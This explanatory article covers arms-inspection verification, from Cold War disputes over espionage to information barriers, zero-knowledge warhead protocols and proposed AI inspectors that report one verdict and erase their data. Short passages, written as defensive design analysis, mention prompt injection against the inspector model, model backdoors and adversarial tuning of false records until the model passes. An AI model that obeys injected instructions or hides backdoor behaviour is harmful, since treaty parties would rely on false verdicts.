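# AI inspectors as an answer to the charge that arms inspection is spying

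## The objection to inspection and the AI proposal

An AI inspector is a proposed arms control tool, an AI model that would examine a country's secret weapons, laboratories or computers, report only whether the country is keeping an agreement, and then erase all the information it had gathered. Its proponents offer it as an answer to the intrusiveness objection, which is that a foreigner who checks compliance also learns military secrets and so does the work of a spy. Governments have raised this objection since the early Cold War, and Soviet leaders did so most insistently.

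Verification means finding out whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. A state can do some of this from outside the other state's territory. Satellites photograph missile fields and shipyards, and seismometers detect underground explosions. Diplomats call such methods "national technical means". A state can learn other things only through on-site inspection, in which people or instruments check from inside the other state's territory or facilities. The inspected state is called the host, and the state or international body inspecting it is the inspecting side. In a treaty between two powers, each is usually both.

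Some arms agreements have relied entirely on monitoring from outside. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) cite the Soviet-American agreements of 1972 on missile launchers and missile defences in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a report from a disarmament research centre in Vienna. Launchers are large and hard to hide, but a nuclear warhead fits in a bunker, and Mayhew and colleagues expect that a treaty limiting warheads themselves would need more intrusive inspection than any treaty so far. Nobody is close to signing such a treaty, and the last one limiting the two largest arsenals has expired without a replacement.

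### The complaint in Soviet words

The first round of this dispute concerned the atomic bomb. On 14 June 1946, Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to a United Nations commission (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world and would license and inspect the rest, with "adequate ingress and egress" for its representatives. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

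Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. He wanted a convention banning nuclear weapons first and measures to ensure its observance only afterwards, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. In July he told a committee that the inspection Baruch had in mind was "not reconcilable with the principle of sovereignty of states", according to a press release reproduced in Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress. Another Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, was blunter in private, telling one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside".

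Neither man spoke of spying. The complaint of 1946 was about who would give orders on Soviet soil. Wu records that Soviet negotiators would accept periodic visits to declared plants, but not permanent inspectors. In November Stalin approved a call for "special inspection bodies" under the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto (the cables are in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). But he had launched a crash programme to build his own bomb fifteen months earlier, so it is hard to know how much the offer meant.

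By 1955, inspection was being called espionage. At the Geneva summit that July, President Eisenhower proposed what soon became known as Open Skies. As Eisenhower (1955) described it to the Soviet premier a few months later in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, the two countries would exchange information about their military establishments and permit "reciprocal aerial inspection". He had first explained the idea in person to Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, at a buffet during the summit. Bohlen (1955), an American ambassador who recorded the conversation in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev thought the flights would merely give both intelligence services "confirmation of the present fragmentary information that they possessed".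 He said the right way to lower tension was to cut armaments, which the plan would not do.

Eisenhower then told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that Zhukov would surely have given many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that such photographs were valuable in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure each side against surprise attack. Pravda, the party newspaper, denounced the offer as "spying", the American magazine Time reported two years later.

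The charge came up again in the long talks on banning nuclear tests. In 1962 Time paraphrased Moscow as holding that inspection "would amount to legalized espionage". On 25 July of that year Khrushchev, by now also premier, discussed the matter with Llewellyn Thompson, the departing American ambassador. According to Thompson's cables, in the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the conversations, Thompson complained of a Soviet "obsession with secrecy". Khrushchev allowed that his side might give secrecy too much importance, but said the American military was "obsessed with desire acquire ever more information". He said the Americans wanted to know where his rocket bases were, and that although every country had spies, sending a U-2, the American high-altitude spy plane, across a frontier was essentially an act of war.

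Thompson defended a compromise, the American "zonal plan", under which inspection would grow with disarmament. If the Soviet Union gave up 30 percent of its arms in the first stage, inspectors could enter only 30 percent of its zones. Khrushchev rejected this, saying that his bases were few and the Americans knew where they were, so they could easily arrange to inspect them all. He added that nobody could check a 30 percent cut without knowing the total. Thompson thought these arguments were weak, but the one about the total holds for any percentage cut under any treaty.

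Khrushchev also mentioned photographs of airfields and factories that his own people had shown him. The photographs did not reveal what the planes were for or what the factories made. He meant that a state can always hide what matters, which is also the standard argument for letting inspectors inside.

Three days later, on his way home, Thompson cabled his guess at the motive. He wrote that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative ...".

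### Why the complaint was reasonable

Suppose a treaty limits the number of missiles, and inspectors must visit the missiles to count them. They learn where each missile is, which roads lead to it, how many guards it has and how many missiles there are in all. Only the total bears on the treaty, and even the exact total is more than the inspectors strictly need to know, because they only have to check whether it is under the limit.

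Location is probably the most damaging secret for the host to lose, since an enemy can aim at a missile once he knows where it is. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), in *Verification*, said Moscow had refused Open Skies for this reason. Both were Soviet foreign ministry officials writing after their government had accepted inspection. They explained that the flights would have let the United States aim its nuclear weapons more accurately. Because it had many times more of them than the Soviet Union, better aim raised the prospect of a first strike that left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate.

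American records support them. *The politics of verification*, a chapter in a 1985 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draws on documents showing that in 1955 the United States had the weapons for such a strike and mainly lacked accurate and complete target data. Open Skies would have supplied that data. The same documents show that American leaders feared a Soviet surprise attack, so the offer could have been sincere and still dangerous for the Soviet Union to accept.

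The weaker side has reason to hide how many missiles it has, as well as where they are. A rival who fears hundreds of missiles has reason to act more carefully than one who knows there are only a few dozen, and a small force is easier to destroy in one strike if the attacker knows its locations. Khrushchev's talk of rocket bases is therefore quite consistent with Thompson's guess about weakness.

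The problem did not end with the Soviet Union. Detailed, current data on missiles and bombers can still "facilitate the targeting" of them, as Mayhew and colleagues observe, so inspection protocols tend to forbid whatever they do not expressly allow. Americans have objected to inspection too. In 1928 Soviet diplomats proposed on-site inspection where one state had well-founded suspicions of another, but according to Kokeyev and Androsov, the American government of the 1920s had told its own delegates that it would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies. SIPRI quotes an exchange from decades later in which a US senator suggested that Americans would not want communists running around their defence plants. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, replied that he doubted the aircraft maker Lockheed would enjoy seeing Soviet colonels in its secret workshops.

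### The American reply

American officials answered that a promise to disarm is worthless if nobody can check it. Baruch told the commission in 1946 that before a country gives up its winning weapons, it "must have more than words to reassure it". Smith (1946) warned Washington from Moscow, in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, that Gromyko's counter-proposal tended to "obscure the basic issue, which is inspection". A decade later Eisenhower told Bulganin that disarmament plans would be "a mirage" without systems of inspection and control.

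The American and Soviet governments came closest to the root of their disagreement in 1961, just after they had signed a joint statement of principles for disarmament talks. John McCloy, an adviser to the American president, told his Soviet counterpart that verification would have to cover the arms each side kept as well as those it gave up, because a state that destroyed a hundred missiles in front of inspectors might have five hundred more hidden in a forest. Valerian Zorin, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, replied that his government favoured strict control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments". Inspecting the arms that remained would have required the Soviet Union to hand over something very like a list of targets, but without such inspection, hidden missiles would have gone unchecked.

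SIPRI wrote that the Americans saw promises without control as "empty gestures", while the Soviet side saw verification without disarmament as "tantamount to espionage". Semyon Tsarapkin, who represented Moscow in the test-ban talks, said that discussing control before agreeing to disarm was like arguing over whether to keep a bearskin in the refrigerator or in mothballs while the bear was still in the woods. SIPRI imagined the Americans replying that a hunter may sensibly ask whether the skin will keep before he goes out to shoot the bear.

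These positions conflict less than they seem to. McCloy needed to know only whether the total was within the limit, and Khrushchev wanted to protect nearly everything else an inspector would learn while finding that out. A human inspector can't avoid learning more than the total, because he has to see the missiles to count them, and afterwards he remembers what he saw and reports to his own government. Both men might have accepted a go-between that saw everything, gave only the answer and kept nothing, which is the role now proposed for an AI system.

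### Two checks on any inspecting device

Engineers have worked for decades on a much smaller intermediary device, called an information barrier, that measures a secret object and displays only a pass or a fail. A simple one might be a box with a radiation detector inside and two lamps on the lid. The host brings a sealed container and declares that it holds a nuclear warhead. The detector measures the neutrons and gamma rays that come out, and a circuit compares them with agreed values. A green lamp lights if they fit, and a red one if they do not.

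The host worries that an inspection will leak the warhead's design. The materials around the plutonium or uranium distort the radiation, and the distortions can reveal how the warhead is built. If someone has hidden a memory chip or a radio in the box, the inspectors will get the design. So the host's engineers take the box apart and test it to satisfy themselves that only the lamps carry information out. This process is called certification. *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015), a talk from Sandia, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, defines it as the process by which a host gains confidence that its sensitive information remains secure.

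The inspecting side worries that the host, which has handled the box, may have rewired it so that the green lamp lights for a drum of radioactive scrap. The inspectors therefore want to examine the box themselves and test it on known material. This is authentication, which by Marleau's definition gives the monitoring party confidence that the reported result reflects the true state of the object.

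A device has to pass both checks, certification by the host and authentication by the inspectors. The paper *Information barriers and authentication* makes these the two criteria for any information barrier, and MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, likewise start from a system that both parties must trust. But each check interferes with the other. After certifying the device, the host does not want inspectors to touch it again in case they add something, while inspectors who have authenticated it do not want to leave it alone with the host. After the device has measured a real warhead, the host also has strong reason to let nobody look inside. Mayhew and colleagues describe several systems for identifying warheads as fairly mature, yet no treaty has used one.

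An AI inspector would face the same two checks, with more at stake. The box checks one container and lights one lamp, but a model that read the records of a whole missile force, a laboratory or a data centre would hold more secrets than a human inspector could remember. An engineer can also trace a simple circuit from the detector to the lamps, while nobody can yet do the same for a large AI model, because its behaviour comes from training rather than a written design. The host would have to be satisfied that the verdict carried no hidden message and that the model's memory had been erased, and the inspecting side that the host had neither tampered with the model nor given it false information.

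Another problem is that the country best able to build an AI inspector may well be a party to the agreement. Its rival would then have to let a machine built by the other side into its most secret sites. It is unclear whether anyone can build an AI inspector that keeps the host's secrets and still gives the inspecting side true answers, or whether a rival would let one in if the leading AI power built it.

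## The case for AI inspectors that report only a verdict

An AI inspector would do for arms control roughly what a sniffer dog does for luggage. A police officer who suspects that a bag holds a bomb can open it, but then he also sees the owner's letters and medicines. With a well-trained dog, he learns only whether there is a bomb. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, used this example in a 2018 talk about surveillance and, at the end, applied it to arms agreements, where an audit can expose the details of weapons systems or the intellectual property of private laboratories.

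*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the same example of the dog. Structured transparency means arranging who learns what, so that only an agreed fact is revealed. The secret ballot is an old case of it, since the public learns the totals but nobody learns how anyone else voted.

Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, which carry over easily to arms control. "Input privacy" means that nobody sees the host's records while the inspector works on them. "Output privacy" means that nobody can infer the records from the verdict. Together these cover most of what a host wants from certification. The inspecting side cares more about "input verification", which shows that the records are genuine, and "output verification", which shows that the agreed analysis produced the verdict. "Flow governance" determines who may change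 the rules, and in a treaty neither side could be free to change them alone. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that privacy and verification are in tension, as they are in the box with two lamps.

In *Security without dystopia*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2024) applied the idea to security between states and proposed building such arrangements from standard parts. Redaction removes sensitive material, such as the map coordinates in a missile inventory, before anyone sees it. Query filtering restricts which questions the inspecting side may ask, and rate limiting restricts how often. AI software searches the protected data for particular threats, such as a biological weapons programme, and passes on only what the parties have agreed to reveal. Drexler argued that governments could use these tools to reassure each other about their forces, and so have less reason to arm out of fear.

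The limits on questions matter because yes-or-no answers that each reveal very little can together reveal a lot. Suppose the inspecting side could ask anything about one mobile missile launcher somewhere in Russia, which covers about 17 million square kilometres. It could ask whether the launcher was in the western half of the country, then halve the remaining area with each further question. Twenty-five answers would place the launcher in one of about 34 million equal areas, each smaller than a square kilometre. A filter that allows only the question "Is the total within the limit?" prevents this.

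Arms inspectors have worked under a crude kind of redaction for years. Under New START, the Russian-American treaty that expired in February 2026, they checked how many warheads a missile carried by counting its re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on their way down. The host covered the cones, then the inspectors counted the bumps, as Morić and Korda (2025) explain in *Inspections without Inspectors*. The more a cover hides, the less inspectors can confirm, and Russian inspectors disliked the hard covers on American Trident missiles because they worried that a missile might carry more than the eight warheads it was supposed to.

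### Why it matters that a machine can forget

A cover hides the warhead from a human inspector, but he still sees and remembers the base around it. He can promise not to reveal what he saw, but the host can't check that he keeps his promise.

Trask and colleagues use the term "copy problem" for the fact that whoever receives a piece of information controls it from then on, and the giver cannot take it back. The damage is worse because facts usually come bundled together. A doorman who only needs to know that a customer is old enough also sees the name and address on the driving licence. The customer can't cut out the date of birth and show only that, because the scrap would prove nothing. Two states could hire a neutral third party to inspect for both, but the third party would then hold both states' secrets, and somebody would have to watch it.

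An AI model can be returned to the state it was in before it read a document. What a model has learned is stored in its parameters, a very long list of numbers set by training. When the trained model reads a document, the text passes through a separate working memory, and the parameters need not change. The operator can therefore restore the model by clearing that memory and restarting the machine, and an engineer can confirm this by comparing the parameters before and after. No such test exists for a human inspector. The operator must also erase any logs and temporary files, and must not use a model that stores notes between sessions, as many commercial assistants do.

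In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to deter one another from racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. Each state would then badly want to know what is happening in its rival's data centres. They suggest that AI systems could inspect the rival's projects and give a simple verdict on compliance. They argue that people could not fill this role as easily because they might pick up secrets by accident or leak them.

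The paper calls the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible" and gives it only a short passage. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a commentary on the paper, Hendrycks went a little further. He wrote that AI systems "outputting single-bit compliance signals", meaning a single yes or no, might make states much more willing to accept inspection, and that technical work on such tools was worth pursuing aggressively.

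Garfinkel had offered other reasons for preferring software to people. Software can keep reliable records of what it did. An auditor can check one program that runs in a thousand places instead of a thousand officers. The program's error rate can be measured, while hardly anyone knows how often a given officer's suspicions are right. Software is also less prone to certain abuses. Garfinkel's example was analysts at the US National Security Agency, who had looked up their partners and former partners often enough to have a slang word for it, "LoveInt". He also said that people can often read a program's source code, but this reason does not apply to large AI models.

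### The trusted capable model environment

The fullest design is the trusted capable model environment, which Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind proposed in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025). They had businesses, landlords and regulators in mind and do not discuss arms control, but the regulator they describe has much the same problem as an arms inspector.

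They introduce the design with a classic puzzle in which two people want to know who is richer without telling each other what they own. If both trusted the same friend, they could whisper their figures to the friend, who would announce the answer. Shumailov and colleagues give the friend's part to an AI model. The two people first agree on four things:

- the model itself;
- the prompt, meaning the exact instruction, which here tells the model to say "first" if A is larger than B and "second" if it is not;
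- the allowed inputs, which here are two whole numbers of limited size;
- the allowed outputs, which here are the words "first" and "second".

Each person then enters a figure. The model compares the two, a filter blocks any output except the two permitted words, and the system resets. Both people learn who is richer. The poorer one also learns that the other has more than the figure he entered, which no design could prevent because it follows from the answer.

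The inputs are also limited to whole numbers so that no participant can hide an instruction to the model in them. If participants could type whatever they liked, one of them might tell the model to ignore the figures and answer "first".

The model deserves this trust only if three conditions hold. First, it must be stateless, meaning it retains nothing from one use to the next. Second, the paths by which information enters and leaves must be fixed in advance, and the parties must be able to verify that the agreed model, prompt and restrictions are in force. Third, the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task.

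Shumailov and colleagues offer a thought experiment about how this could work in hardware. Engineers build a published AI model directly into a chip, then X-ray the chip and compare the image with the blueprints to check that nobody has added anything. The chip's memory loses its contents without power, and an erasure procedure also clears it. The chip sits inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and the operators reset it by switching it off and on again. It can answer only with a whole number from one to ten.

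However many state secrets such a machine reads, each answer it gives can be only one of ten messages, which carries at most about 3.3 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. The host can rely on this limit without trusting the model's discretion, provided that the cage and the filter work and that somebody controls the number of questions. In this respect the design is stronger than any oath of secrecy, which does not limit how much a human inspector is able to reveal.

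The chip does not exist, so for now Shumailov and colleagues would use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of an ordinary chip that hides a computation even from the machine's owner. When a program starts there, the chip computes a short digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone who knows the agreed program's fingerprint can then check remotely that the chip is running that program. If the inspector ran on a computer in the host's territory, the inspecting side could use this check to detect a swapped model.

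Attestation identifies the program but does not show whether it gives good answers. A badly trained inspector would pass the check as easily as a good one, so Shumailov and colleagues list model quality as a separate requirement.

It is also unclear who would run the machine. Shumailov and colleagues say there is no established standard and suggest a neutral host that all participants trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from a research group at Oxford, proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, which would at least remove the need to agree on a neutral country.

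### Why the inspector has to be a learned model

In 1982, cryptographers solved the puzzle of how two rich people can learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Their methods let two parties compute an answer together while each keeps its own figures secret, and the security rests on mathematics rather than on trust in a model. Shumailov and colleagues accept that cryptography is the better choice for such problems.

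The older methods require someone to write the question as an exact calculation. That is easy for "Is A larger than B?" and still possible for "Is the number of missiles below 700?", but some questions can't be written this way. In one of the paper's examples, research groups want to know whether they are working on the same problem without showing each other their plans. There is no formula for deciding whether two descriptions of unfinished research amount to the same project, but a competent reader can usually tell, and a language model often can too.

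Treaties contain many questions like this. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans work on germs and toxins for hostile purposes and permits it for peaceful ones, such as making vaccines. The same freezer, microbe and many of the same experiments can serve either purpose, so an inspector has to read records of what the scientists did and judge whether the peaceful explanation is credible.

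Suppose two states agree that an AI inspector will check a laboratory that says it develops vaccines. They have to ask the inspector about evidence in the laboratory's records, rather than whether the scientists mean harm. *Verification for International AI Governance* leaves aside agreements that are solely about beliefs or intentions, because even a perfect verifier would have nothing to observe. The states might tell the inspector to answer "violation" only if the records describe work to make a microbe more harmful and the declared vaccine research does not explain that work. Otherwise, it could answer "no violation found" or "records insufficient".

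The laboratory then loads copies of its notebooks, purchase orders, freezer inventories and animal test results. The model compares them, which might show that the laboratory bought far more growth medium than its declared experiments would use, or that the notebooks have no entries for three months when the animal house was busy. Everything falls into one of four groups.

| Material | Who can see it | What happens afterwards |
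|---|---|---|
| The model, the prompt and the list of permitted answers | Both states | Both states keep them for the next inspection |
| The copied laboratory records | The model only | The system erases them, and the laboratory keeps the originals |
| The model's working notes and its reasons | Nobody | The system erases them |
| The verdict | Both states | Both states keep it |

The inspecting state never learns which vaccines the laboratory is working on, who works there or how good they are, all of which a human team would learn from reading the same notebooks.

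A closely related proposal gives the inspector more initiative. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches*, a collection of ideas for AI tools that help people cooperate, describes an AI auditor that two organisations hire together. It reads all of one organisation's data, asks for anything important that seems to be missing, answers questions that both organisations set in advance, sends its report to both, and then deletes the data. Asking for missing documents would help against a host that hands over only the innocent notebooks. If only the host receives these requests, they need not leak anything to the rival. In a later version, robots might visit the offices and interview the staff. The sketch rates the idea as technologically difficult because the really useful versions may need very high reliability.

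A verdict of "violation" is not enough on its own, because no government would accept an accusation without reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which one country writes a program that the other must run on the traffic of its AI systems. The program can send back little more than "permitted" or "not permitted". Anything marked "not permitted" can then go to a multinational committee that works on computers with no outside connection.

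An AI inspector keeps an honest host's secrets from people unless it raises a false alarm. If it wrongly accused one honest laboratory in a hundred, under a treaty providing for two hundred inspections a year, about two honest laboratories a year would have to open their notebooks to foreigners. That is still far better for the hosts than two hundred visits by human inspectors. Garfinkel likewise argued that the more accurate the dog is, the better it protects privacy.

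### What the design takes for granted

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees of a trusted capable model environment are "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptographic methods, which come with proofs. They think this is partly unavoidable because ordinary language is imprecise, and no one can fully prove that a model has correctly answered a question that has no exact form. Learned models are attractive for reading notebooks because they can handle this imprecision, but their answers come without proof.

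They also assume that someone has vetted the model before use and found no known vulnerabilities or backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that its builder can trigger later. The landlord and tenant in another of their examples might reasonably trust a well-known company's model. Two nuclear powers could not, and vetting the model would be a large part of their problem.

Even the choice of model involves a trade-off. Full attestation in practice requires a published model, because the parties can't check a program they aren't allowed to see. But a party that wanted to cheat could then download the model and adjust false records until the model returned "no violation found".

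Shumailov and colleagues also concede weaknesses in the hardware. An outsider can sometimes learn what a protected chip is doing by measuring how long it takes or how much power it draws, and they expect their own design to have this weakness. They also report that, as of January 2025, the protected modes of the H100 and H200, two widely used Nvidia AI chips, did not keep data in the chip's memory confidential or guarantee that the chip retained nothing. Operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on between uses. Later chips may protect data better.

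They also ran one small test of a model's competence, giving Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheap Google model from 2024, a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points, each with a proposed colouring in three colours. The model had to say whether any two connected points shared a colour, which a few lines of ordinary code can check without error. It was right only 35 percent of the time. It approved only 14 percent of the correct colourings, though 83 percent of the colourings it approved were correct. Models have improved enormously since then, so the score is a poor guide to what a current one could do. The model did better when it wrote code to check the colouring than when it judged by itself, and this finding is more lasting. An AI inspector would probably do best to count missiles with ordinary software and use its own judgement only for the notebooks.

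### Watching from orbit instead

A quite different proposal also uses AI and spares the host a visit from foreigners. Morić and Korda, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that tracks nuclear arsenals, want satellites to take over the work of the New START inspectors. Russia suspended its part in that treaty in 2023, when President Putin complained that the Americans "keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities". Morić and Korda doubt that Moscow will agree to regular on-site inspections again soon, and they offer their scheme for use until it does.

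Morić and Korda call their method "cooperative technical means". The host would help the satellites, whereas national technical means require only that it does not interfere. The inspecting side would name a missile silo and a time, and the host would open the lid as a satellite passed over. The host could also take the nose cover off a missile so that the inspecting side could count the re-entry vehicles in satellite images. They argue that the host would not need to hide the re-entry vehicles under a shroud, because a camera several hundred kilometres away could not make out their exact dimensions or materials.

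Radar satellites can photograph an air base at night and through cloud, and an AI algorithm finds the nuclear bombers in the images, counts them and sorts them by type. When the sky clears, the system directs a sharper optical camera to read a code painted on each aircraft. Human analysts, whom Morić and Korda call remote inspectors, then check that each bomber is where the host declared it.

There is some evidence that watching from a distance catches large violations. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended the treaty, the US State Department still judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above its limits. Morić and Korda concede that their scheme would at first be less likely to catch cheating than one with on-site inspections, but they expect it to improve as analysts learn each base's normal activity.

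The AI in this proposal belongs to the inspecting state, which keeps every image and may study it indefinitely. The host is protected by distance and by its control over what it uncovers. The scheme therefore doesn't address Khrushchev's worry about revealing where the launchers are, and both sides would in fact declare those locations. Russia had accepted such declarations under New START, so disclosing locations may no longer be a serious obstacle between Moscow and Washington.

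A satellite can count re-entry vehicles but cannot distinguish real warheads from decoys, so the count gives only an upper limit on the number of real warheads. It also cannot read a laboratory's notebooks or the code running in a data centre. The inspecting side would still need to get something inside to examine those.

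## The case for simpler devices and cryptographic proofs

Inspections could use a simpler device or program instead of an AI model. Since the 1980s, physicists and cryptographers have worked on instruments and programs that reveal one agreed fact about a secret object, and many have tried to keep these simple enough for both sides to inspect. The trusted part of such a system, meaning every part whose failure could leak a secret or falsify an answer, would contain no learned model.

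Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control has relied on physical measurements. Trained experts can check these for themselves against objective standards. AI has no equivalent, because methods for working out what goes on inside a model do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz were writing about inspecting military AI, but an AI inspector would have the same problem.

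### Counting neutrons outside a missile

An early instrument of this kind came out of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned Soviet and American ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25, which Moscow planned to station at some of the old SS-20 bases. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that it might hide an SS-20.

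The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the Soviet Union agreed, after considerable discussion, to let inspectors measure the neutrons from outside the canister. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each type, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them on the spot. At later inspections both sides recorded the data. A missile passed if its reading came within 50 percent of the benchmark. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister and let the inspectors look. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened.

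The reading was so crude that the Soviet side could let the Americans keep a copy. Yet it was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia.

Sandia Lab News, the laboratory's newspaper, reports that Sandia designed the detector and that inspectors later used it under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear contained no nuclear material. The U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* required the inspecting side under START to provide a sample of each item of its equipment for the host to buy or examine. The detector was simple enough that the host could realistically certify it by taking one apart.

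### Distrust moves from the weapon to the box

A rough neutron count can distinguish one warhead from three, but it cannot show that an object is a genuine warhead. That takes a much more detailed measurement, which contains design secrets. Engineers addressed this with the information barrier, the box with two lamps.

Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* lists many prototype inspection devices. American laboratories began work on them in 1988, and in 2000 they showed visiting Russian officials an information barrier that tested six properties of plutonium. Russian scientists demonstrated their own device in 2009, Britain and Norway designed one together, and a Chinese weapons institute completed one in 2011. Some devices check for agreed properties, such as the presence of plutonium, while others compare the object with a reference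 warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

A barrier gives both sides something new to distrust. The inspectors no longer have to take the host's word about the weapon, but they have to trust that the device's lamp isn't rigged, and the host has to trust that the device has no hidden leak. Yan and Glaser call these fears "serious obstacles" to adopting any such system.

Modern electronics make the fears hard to settle. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that the chips in a barrier are likely to have millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Other researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger. Kowitt and colleagues think this helps, but an old computer still runs software that somebody has to check.

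### A measurement that comes out flat

Another way to avoid the problem is never to record the secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces someone a statement is true while revealing nothing more. Cryptographers introduced it in the 1980s for mathematical statements. In a 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed applying the idea to physical objects and explained it with marbles.

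Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the pair he left, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags held the same number. He still doesn't know how many marbles were in either bag, because he doesn't know how many were in the buckets to begin with. If Alice had put unequal numbers in one pair, Bob would miss it only if he left that pair until last, which is one chance in ten.

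*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in Nature in 2014, reports tests of such a protocol for warheads in computer simulations. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and strikes an array of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the detector counts form a picture of the inside, much as an X-ray does, and the host must keep this picture secret.

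Before the inspection, the two sides agree on a total count that every detector should reach, say 1,200. The host, working alone, preloads each detector with the difference between that total and the counts a genuine warhead will add. The figures below are invented.

| Detector | Loaded in advance | A genuine warhead adds | Total | A fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 500 | 700 | 1,200 | 700 | 1,200 |
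| Middle | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 650 | 1,450 |
| Right | 300 | 900 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,200 |

The inspectors see only the totals. A genuine warhead gives 1,200 everywhere, which they could have predicted before they arrived. A fake gives a different total in some places.

The random scatter in the counts must not reveal anything about the warhead either. A count that averages 1,200 typically varies by about 35, the square root of 1,200. If the host could load exactly 800 counts, only the warhead's own 400 would vary, and over many inspections inspectors could work out the 400 from the size of the variation. So the host loads the detectors by exposing them to neutrons, which makes the preload vary too. The scatter of the sum is then the same for every detector, because it depends only on the agreed total.

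A host with a fake warhead could load the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare at least two detector arrays, and the inspector decides at the last moment which one goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. The fake fails if both arrays suit the real warhead. If one suits the fake, the inspector has an even chance of putting it behind the reference warhead, in which case both objects fail. Glaser (2015), in a talk at Los Alamos, put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five. After sixteen fair rounds, a cheating host would have one chance in 65,536 of passing them all.

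Those odds assume that the measurement never errs. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula that allows for error. If the measurement misses one mismatch in ten, a cheating host's chance of passing each round rises from 50 to 55 percent, but the chance of passing all sixteen is still only about one in 14,000. If an honest host's genuine warhead fails one round in twenty by chance, it will probably fail at least once in sixteen, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on when to test again.

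Philippe and colleagues also built the system. They used glass tubes filled with a gel containing tiny droplets of liquid, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles stay, so the host can load a tube in advance, and the tube has no electronics to tamper with. Aluminium and steel cubes under a hood stood in for the warhead. When the arrangement matched the reference, the seven tubes gave a flat result, within the expected scatter. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one produced differences far too large to be chance. Replacing a single steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to distinguish from chance, which alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 percent of the time. They recommend a stricter test or more repetitions for changes this small.

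A panel of weapons laboratory experts had already reviewed the scheme in a tabletop exercise at Sandia. In their *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) liked the inspector's last-minute choice, which gives the inspecting side a part in the measurement without access to the data. Their main objection was that the test shows only that objects are alike, so all the items the host declared could match and still be empty containers. Somebody must first establish that the reference warhead is real, perhaps by taking it from a deployed missile that the inspectors choose and guarding it from then on.

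The result is also flat only if everything goes right. When an object fails, bumps in the result reveal something about its shape. Philippe and colleagues regard this as a deterrent to cheating, but the panel listed misalignment of the object and detectors among the ways an honest host might reveal information.

### A barrier made of parts that people can see

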